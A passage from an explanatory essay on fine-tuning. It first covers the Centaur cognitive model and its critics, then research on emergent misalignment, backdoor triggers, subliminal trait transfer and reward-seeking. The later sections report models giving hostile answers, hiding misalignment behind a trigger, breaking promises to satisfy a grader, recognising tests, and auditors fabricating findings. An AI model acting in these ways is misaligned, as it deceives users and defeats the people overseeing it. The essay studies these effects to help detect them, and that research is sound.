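In the second test, participants travelled by magic carpet, whereas the training data included only a spaceship version of the task. In the third, the specialised model had to use parameters fitted to a task with two machines. Its score of 0.98 is little better than the 1.10 (ln 3) expected from random guessing among three machines, so much of Centaur's lead there is due to the specialised model's poor predictions. Logical reasoning is the furthest from the training data, which contained no experiments on it. Tuning also improved the scores in six other new kinds of task, and the improvement was clear in five of them.

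In a harder test, Binz and colleagues let Centaur run on its own, feeding its choices back in as if a participant had made them. In a slot machine task, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, some people plan ahead and others repeat choices that were rewarded, and Centaur's simulated runs showed a similar mixture.

### Comparison with brain scans

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's internal activity could predict brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the carpet task or an abstract version of it. They ran the same sessions through Centaur, recorded the numbers passing between its layers, and fitted a linear regression from those numbers to the activity in each brain region. Centaur's numbers predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer tested, and much better than the internal quantities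 of a specialised model.

The prediction was most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand. Participants answered with that hand, so Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur's accuracy in predicting the choices may explain this result. A model can match brain activity in this way without processing information as the brain does. In a second set of scans, of five people reading sentences, tuning improved the match only slightly (P = 0.045 over all layers, not significant in any single layer).

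### Does Centaur use the task?

Several critics suspect that Centaur relies on a shortcut. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can predict many of them from earlier ones without using the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat specialised models even when they gave it only the history of choices and not the task. When they removed the history in other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models. The preprint reports a similar result. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice without the earlier ones in two experiments, it only matched the specialised models.

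Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for four tasks by removing the instructions, removing everything except the choices, or replacing the instructions with an order always to output J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when only the choices remained. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also report that it did significantly better with the original text than with the altered text in every comparison.

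The test with the misleading order is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is tuned to predict what a participant will do, and the text after the order showed a participant who often pressed other keys, so it is sensible to predict that this person will keep ignoring the order. Removing the instructions is a fairer test, but the remaining text still describes each tree and the points it earned, so a reader could largely work out the task.

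Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, separated these sources of information. They tuned 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and altered the text for eight of them in 27 experiments. To measure what each change cost, they calculated

R = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, ln k is 0.693. If a model's score worsens from 0.44 to 0.48, R is 0.213/0.253 = 0.84, so the model keeps 84 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

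| Text given to the model | Average R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| With vague words such as "a shape" or "some points" for what people saw and earned | −0.12 |
| Only a minimal instruction and the earlier choices | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions barely reduced Centaur's advantage, as Liu and Ding had found, but hiding what participants saw and earned eliminated it. Xie and Zhu's result held for the tasks they had studied but not for most others. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. The predictions changed, as they should, in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer, but hardly changed in a task where the trials were independent.

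These results show that earlier choices are not generally enough, but they give a less exact measure of how much each kind of information contributes. A model that lacked information could give every option the same probability and get an R of 0. Negative values mean that the altered texts made the models' predictions worse than that, so part of the loss probably comes from wording that was absent from their training data. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models rather than Centaur, although several of them matched Centaur's accuracy.

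### How far the predictions carry

Liu and Ding call the problem overfitting. Centaur's developers have since published evidence against a strict version of that claim. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. On tasks absent from Centaur's training data, tuning improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). By contrast, the tuning that turns language models into assistants made them worse at predicting people in nearly every comparison, and the gap has grown in newer models.

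Oh and Gobet's results on Psych-201 are less encouraging. All 14 of their tuned models beat the best untuned one, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 new experiments. Model size mattered little on familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur if its added matrices had a rank of 32 or more. Larger models were clearly better on new experiments. Tuning on Psych-101 therefore helps most with the kinds of experiment it contains, and performance on other kinds depends heavily on the base model.

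The developers had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* The article quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the critics have shifted the burden of proof but have not refuted the wider programme, since they tested only four tasks.

### A memory for 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur outside the normal range of human behaviour. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news report republished by Kritik Bakis, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually recall about seven. His team could also prompt it to give a reaction time of one millisecond.

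A transformer can draw on all the text it has received, so Centaur's architecture doesn't limit its memory the way the brain limits ours. In the preprint, Centaur predicted held-out participants in a digit memory experiment much better than a specialised model did (0.55 compared with 0.94, where lower is better). It had apparently learned how people perform on the lists in that experiment without acquiring a general memory limit. Centaur failed by going far beyond what any person could do, whereas weather networks stayed too close to their training data when predicting record heat. Good scores on ordinary examples did not reveal either problem.

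Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur could account for how long people take to answer. They used a separate statistical formula to convert Centaur's uncertainty into a reaction time, based on the rule that people respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain. Centaur itself has no mechanism that takes time to decide.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), by Bowers and colleagues, adds that even if Centaur behaved exactly like a human, this would not explain anything about the mind. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works differently inside.

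The developers' position on this is mixed. In their preprint, they say Centaur meets nine of Newell's 12 criteria for a theory of cognition. Any large language model can easily meet several of these, such as using language and drawing on vast knowledge. They also count Centaur as operating in real time, because it takes about 30 minutes to simulate a session that takes a person about 20. But in the published paper, they describe turning the model into a unified theory as the next step, which implies that it isn't one yet. Binz also said that other researchers still needed to validate the model, according to Whalen in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*.

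A simulator can be useful without being a theory. Musslick (2025) compares simulated participants with AlphaFold, which is useful although it does not model how proteins fold. On this view, a simulator has to reproduce known effects and generalise to new experiments but need not explain them. Oh and Gobet likewise propose using such models only to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable at all. A theory that predicts much less than that estimate is missing something. They trust the estimate only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101, and the test with 256 digits suggests they are right to be cautious.

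### What the developers cannot know

Llama may have learned about these experiments before Binz and colleagues tuned it, so they checked with a method that detects memorised text. When a model has memorised a text, the later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so the total log-probability falls at first and then levels off early. The method fits the curve −A(1 − e^(−Bx)) to this total after x tokens, and a large B suggests memorisation. None of the experiments reached the threshold for suspecting memorisation.

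According to the preprint, the check covered each text only up to the first human choice, so it tested the instructions but not the behaviour. It is also designed to detect memorised wording, and Binz and colleagues had written the transcripts themselves. Llama could have trained on the original articles, which describe how people typically behave in these tasks, or on the raw data, which had to be public for an experiment to be included. The check would probably miss both. In *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, Palminteri, who helped to develop the method, treats contaminated test items and undisclosed training as general problems for psychological studies of language models.

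Centaur and Llama share the same pretraining, so earlier exposure to the experiments cannot alone explain why Centaur is better, though tuning may have brought out knowledge that Llama already had. Centaur's lead over specialised models is less secure, because those models could not have learned from published results. Researchers could check for such exposure by searching for the experiments in the pretraining data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, since Oh and Gobet tuned versions of both on Psych-101.

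The source of Centaur's abilities would remain unclear even if Meta published Llama's training data. Untuned Llama scored 0.58, close to the specialised models' 0.56, so pretraining had already produced features that help to predict people. Oh and Gobet found the same pattern with Qwen models, where tuning improved the smallest by 0.203 but the largest by only 0.138, because the largest predicted people better before tuning. The added matrices change how Llama's existing features combine, but nobody chose those features or knows which ones the tuning relies on. A feature that predicts human choices might reflect how people reason or how writers describe people. Centaur's architecture doesn't help to settle which, because it contains no theory of the mind. Kieval thinks such a theory can support the claim that a network represents its target.

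### Finding a readable model

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a model that people can read. In one experiment, participants saw two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts of differing reliability, and decided which was better. Earlier researchers had considered three strategies: weighting each expert's rating by reliability, counting all experts equally, or following the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently.

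Binz and colleagues first gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and asked it to explain what participants were doing. One of its explanations was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the data better than the three older strategies, but not as well as Centaur.

They then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions were furthest ahead of the rule's. This method, called scientific regret minimization, separates errors that a better theory could avoid from mere noise. It normally requires a large dataset to train a network for the one experiment, and this experiment had fewer than 100 participants. In the choices they examined, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict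 rule with a mixture:

score = σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.125x₄) + (1 − σ)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

Here x₁ is 1 if the most reliable expert rated the product positively and 0 otherwise, and the other x's are defined the same way for the remaining experts, in descending order of reliability. The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that only the most reliable expert rates product A positively, and only the two least reliable experts rate product B positively. Under the strict rule, B wins by two positive ratings to one. In the mixture, A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.625σ, so A wins if σ is above about 0.62.

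The results below use the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each fitted parameter, so lower values are better.

| Model | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Count ratings, then break ties | 181.7 |
| Centaur | 72.5 |
| Mixture | 71.7 |

A formula with two fitted numbers (σ and one for how consistently people follow the score) thus matched a network with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues take this as evidence that people combine simple rules rather than weighting the experts by reliability. But the mixture is also a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. At σ = 0.3, these are 1, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74, nearly the same as the proportions in the weighting strategy they rejected, which were 1, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67. The main difference is that σ can vary from person to person. The data therefore support weights that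 differ between people, but they don't show that anyone mixes two rules in their head.

The case shows that an opaque model can contribute to psychology. As with the knot theorists' network, the final result does not depend on trusting Centaur, because researchers can test the formula directly on the participants' choices. They can also find faults in the formula, as the weights show, which they could not do by reading Centaur's parameters. The case doesn't answer Bowers's objection to Centaur as a theory, because the explanation is in the formula and nobody learned why Centaur predicted those ten choices correctly.

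It is also a single example, from a Psych-101 task with a simple structure. If Centaur's advantage in another task came from people's habit of repeating themselves, the same method would lead researchers to study that habit instead of how people weigh their options. Centaur may not be necessary for this kind of discovery. Oh and Gobet cite GeCCo, a system in which an ordinary language model, not tuned on behaviour, writes candidate theories as short programs. These programs predicted people's behaviour at least as well as Centaur did, and psychologists could read them from the start.

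## Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Binz and colleagues tuned Llama to predict people's choices and then measured how well it did so. Tuning can also change behaviour that is unrelated to the task and that nobody thought to measure. In the experiments that show this most clearly, researchers knew exactly what the tuning data contained or what earned a reward, but could not predict from this what the model would learn.

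### Insecure code and hostile answers

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each, a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the exchanges dealt with ethics or violence. The team then asked the tuned model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The harmful answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to a user who was bored. On a wider set of questions, chosen before the tests, the rate was about 6 per cent. The team called this effect emergent misalignment. Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

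One control used the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a class on computer security. Models tuned on this version gave almost no harmful answers, so the flaws in the code alone cannot have caused those from models tuned on the original version. The new requests changed what the exchange implied about the writer of the reply, from someone deceiving a user to someone helping a teacher.

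Another version of the training data contained flawed code only when the request included a particular marker. The resulting model gave harmful answers when the marker was present and almost none when it was absent, so a tester who did not know the marker would have found almost nothing wrong. Before publishing, the team also mixed its results into a long list of possible ones and asked how surprising each would be to other researchers, who rated the real ones as highly surprising.

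Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder to compare its features before and after tuning. Several had become more active, and the most important one normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, while weakening it in the tuned models reduced them. Further tuning on a few hundred harmless examples brought the models' answers almost back to normal, though the change may have remained inside the models without affecting the answers tested.

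The effect may be so broad because strengthening this one existing feature can make thousands of deceptive replies more likely at once, whereas a rule that applies only to code would have to be learned separately. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution, meaning a model that fitted the tuning data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, but they searched with only one set of tuning data, so one may still exist.

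They also stress that the effect is uneven. Even on Betley's eight questions, about four in five answers were not misaligned. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers may therefore be able to identify vulnerable questions in advance, but only among the questions they think to test.

The original study used worked examples, but rewards can have a similar effect. Researchers at Anthropic found that models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a partial replication in open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The effect can also be beneficial. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh,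 Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios, and the models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas used for training.

### How well can anyone predict the side effects?

Part of the change after tuning has little to do with what the data are about. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how tuning for one trait shifted others, using 24 traits and three models. As a control, the researchers also tuned the models on data designed to encourage no particular trait. These data shifted the traits too, and the shifts correlated at 0.46 with the average side effects of the other tuning runs. One possible reason is that any further tuning partly undoes the character that developers gave the model in earlier stages.

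This gives a simple way to forecast side effects. Forecasts that assumed every run would act like the neutral data had a correlation of 0.34 with the measured shifts, and using the average of the other runs instead raised this to 0.58. The second forecast is more useful, but it requires researchers to have already tuned the same model many times.

Theories about the meaning of the traits have done less well. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (2026), megasilverfist describes a contest to predict the side effects among 24 traits before seeing the results. The best score the data allowed was about 0.85. The winning outside entry scored 0.36, or 0.28 if its blank cells counted as predictions of no change. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30. All the entries did better than chance, but none came close to 0.85.

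### Number sequences that carry a preference

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case in which even a careful reader would notice nothing in the training data, whereas such a reader of Betley's data could have seen that the code was insecure. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student started as a copy of the original model and never received the instruction.

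When the researchers did this with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning. It also occurred with a teacher tuned on insecure code. Students trained on that teacher's numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

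Transfer usually failed when teacher and student came from different base models and so had different starting weights. For example, a Qwen model did not pick up the preference when trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano. This suggests that the lists did not contain a hidden message about owls, since any capable model should have been able to pick one up.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose that the teacher differs from the shared starting point by a small change in its weights, d, which a gradient step towards loving owls produced. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of slopes that describes how each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. Multiplying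 this by d shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction, and it normally moves at least slightly towards the teacher. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative.

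A model with two weights, u and w, can illustrate this. Its number output is uw, and its liking for owls is u. The teacher starts at u = 1 and w = 1. Tuning raises u to 1.1, which also raises the number output from 1 to 1.1. Two students then each take one gradient step toward matching that output, with a learning rate of 0.25.

| Student's starting weights | Number output before and after | Liking for owls before and after |
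|---|---|---|
| u = 1, w = 1 (same as the teacher's) | 1.00, 1.10 | 1.00, 1.05 |
| u = −1, w = −1 | 1.00, 1.10 | −1.00, −1.05 |

Both students gave the same numbers before and after training. The first now has a stronger preference for owls, as the teacher does, and the second has a weaker one. Real students take many steps and learn from sampled numbers instead of exact outputs, so the theorem explains why transfer can happen but does not guarantee that it will be strong.

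### Why reading the data does not help

The trait lies in slight tendencies spread over the whole dataset. Suppose that the digit 7 normally makes up 10 per cent of a model's digits, and that the instruction about owls raises this to 10.5 per cent. No single list would look odd. But 300,000 digits would include about 31,500 sevens instead of 30,000, while chance would usually shift the count by only about 160 either way. Training can easily pick up such a difference. A statistician could also detect it by comparing the dataset with a clean one from the same model, but could not tell that extra sevens go with owls, because that connection exists only in the weights of the model that generated the numbers and of models that started out like it.

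Filtering by content fails because no item mentions the trait. A filter can work if it compares the models' predictions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, cite an earlier finding that the trait is transmitted through tokens for which the teacher and student make different predictions. Leaving these tokens out of the loss stopped the transfer. To use this method, developers need access to the teacher, including any instruction it received.

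Two studies from October 2026 suggest that inspection is even harder. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teachers that preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion, and found that a student could end up favouring a related colour over its teacher's own. Someone who tested only for the teacher's preference could miss the change.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote the data instead of a teacher, and a judge with a hidden preference scored it. The preference could pass to the student through these scores, even when the student wrote only things like numbers or syllables. The match between the scores and the hidden trait changed as the student's writing changed. In one setting, the match reversed direction during training in all four recorded pairs of runs, but the trait still passed on. Checking the judge's scores at the start would therefore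 have given the wrong forecast.

### An artefact of low-rank tuning?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is much more fragile than it first appeared. They focused on open models, which Cloud and colleagues had tuned by adding small matrices (LoRA), the method used for Centaur. The strength of the effect depended on the rank of these matrices. The table shows how often a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9 per cent.

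| Rank | Answers that named the wolf |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 64 | 46.3% |
| 256 | 22.0% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When Nief and colleagues tuned all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. They also didn't find it in Llama 3.1, but they did find it in Google's Gemma 3.

The wording around the numbers mattered as much as the rank. Each tuning example began with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which gives the model's name and maker. The rank-32 student named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time when the test included this instruction and 12.9 per cent of the time when it did not. Nief and colleagues then tried applying the added matrices only at certain words. Applying them only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for two other animals, so the student had learned to use the model's name as a trigger.

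These experiments show that the effect is unreliable in open models, but calling it an "artefact" goes too far. OpenAI does not disclose how its tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT results depended on low-rank matrices. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image network trained in the ordinary way. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's outputs on images of pure noise, although those outputs were unrelated to digits. Laboratories with little computing power usually use low-rank tuning, so an effect limited to it would still concern many scientists.

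### Learning what the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a model can score well by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the scoring program (the grader) rewards and supplying that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the second pattern reward-seeking and compares it with the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically.

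Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each without the other. A program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to fake a test result because the grader would notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

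To tell the patterns apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model took its grader to reward. They made two copies of the model and trained each on a different set of about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the roles are reversed. The documents did not describe any AI's behavior, because the model might simply have imitated it. Any difference in how the two copies behave shows which party's wishes count for more.

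Both parties have to appear in the documents. In a simpler version, the documents described only what European law required, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership also followed the law because it inferred that the leadership would agree.

The main tests used checkpoints from the capability training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

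| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The team also uses the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which does not shrink artificially when rates are close to 0 or 1. By this measure, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2. In 14 coding tests, the documents covered harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader more, though the trend varied between tests.

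Responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the law, changed comparatively little between checkpoints. This suggests that the effect did not arise simply because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, since those responses should then have strengthened too. The results come from one training run, and they do not show how often the released o3 behaved this way, because it also went through safety training. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they cannot exclude some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents.

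A separate experiment with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, supports the method. Training the model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) made the first attempt to find the same trend in a fully open model, applying the method to OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The trend did not appear. It may require longer reinforcement learning or a more capable model, or it may depend on details of o3's training that OpenAI has not published. The OLMo checkpoints, the documents and all the outputs are public, so other researchers can look for the reason.

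### Why seeking reward could spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, divides the change in a trait's frequency into separate, measurable training pressures. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

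A simplified calculation shows how training in varied environments can favor a general strategy over a narrow habit. Suppose each training step multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeds in that step's environment by 1.05. The habit succeeds in only one environment, while the general strategy succeeds in all of them. If all 200 steps take place in the habit's environment, both strategies gain equally. If the steps are divided evenly among 20 environments, the habit gains from only ten steps and the general strategy from all 200. The general strategy's weight then grows by a factor of 1.05¹⁹⁰, or about 10,600, relative to the habit's, so it can overtake the habit even if it started with 1/10,000 of the habit's weight.

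*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller toy model. The more rarely a model reasons about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be for such reasoning to become dominant. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between training that produces this outcome and training that doesn't is roughly a straight line. Developers usually vary training to prevent narrow shortcuts, but these toy models suggest that doing so could encourage a more general one.

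The model's starting point also matters. In a toy model by the research group Geodesic, strategies that are common when reinforcement learning begins tend to get further ahead of the others, as the strongest starting frequencies did in the addition network. Another possible explanation for the OLMo 3 result is therefore that the model's earlier training may have made it less likely to reason about graders. Researchers could test this by running the same reinforcement learning from different checkpoints.

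### What tests after tuning can find

Comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning reveals changes in whatever the questions cover. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment this way. The method requires no understanding of the weights. Its main weakness is that a changed model can pass every test that lacks the right trigger, such as the hidden marker or the word "Qwen".

Developers now also use AI auditors, which question a model in many scenarios and report anything suspicious. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small auditor that matched a much larger model. In their first attempts, they rewarded the auditor for alarming findings and it learned to fabricate them, which is the kind of problem auditors are supposed to find. Using a different reward and including harmless models in the training set kept false alarms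 rare. Rosu and Wang also cite a recent test in which current auditing systems largely failed against models trained to resist them.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 took a conflict between grader and user for a test and wrote the code the user preferred. A reward-seeker that expects testers to reward loyalty to users would do the same, so this response cannot distinguish a reward-seeker from a loyal model. The team therefore changed the model's beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

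Reading a model's written reasoning is only partly helpful. The two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in about 30 per cent of the transcripts from targeted tests but acted on a grader's apparent wishes in about 40 per cent.

Researchers can predict some effects of fine-tuning by measuring the model's internal response to the tuning data instead of reading the data. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied the preference tuning of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They compared the model's internal activity on the two answers in each pair and calculated how far the difference pointed towards particular values. The resulting predictions, made without any training, had a correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes in the model's values. Ai2 could have used the method to foresee that preference tuning would weaken safety-related values, which supervised tuning had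 strengthened. The method covers only values that researchers have named in advance, so it would be less useful for finding unexpected changes.

### Tuning for scientific work

How much these broad effects matter to a scientist depends on what the tuned model is for. Centaur's users need only its probabilities for a participant's next choice, which they can check against real participants, so a broad change in the model's character would matter little to them. It would matter a great deal if a laboratory tuned a model on its own reports and then used it to write analysis code or judge whether an experiment is safe. For such uses, the laboratory should test the model's behaviour on subjects well outside its tuning data, and tune a second copy on neutral data to find out which changes come from tuning itself.

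Laboratories often tune a model on examples it wrote itself, which is the arrangement most favourable to subliminal learning. The simplest safeguard is to have a model from another family write the examples, which makes hidden transfer much less likely. OLMo 3, for example, learned from answers by Qwen and DeepSeek models, so it could copy the habits visible in their text but probably not preferences hidden in it. Nief and colleagues also found that the strength of transfer varied more between datasets generated with different random seeds than between training runs on one dataset. A laboratory that has checked one batch of model-written data therefore cannot assume the next is harmless. It should test with the opening instructions used in tuning and with others.

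Models trained with rewards need a different precaution, a check against a measurement that wasn't used in training. A chemist might reward a model for proposing molecules that a scoring program predicts will bind to a protein. The model's score will rise if the molecules bind better, but also if the model learns to propose molecules whose binding the program overestimates. To tell which has happened, the chemist could test a sample of the proposals for binding in the laboratory.
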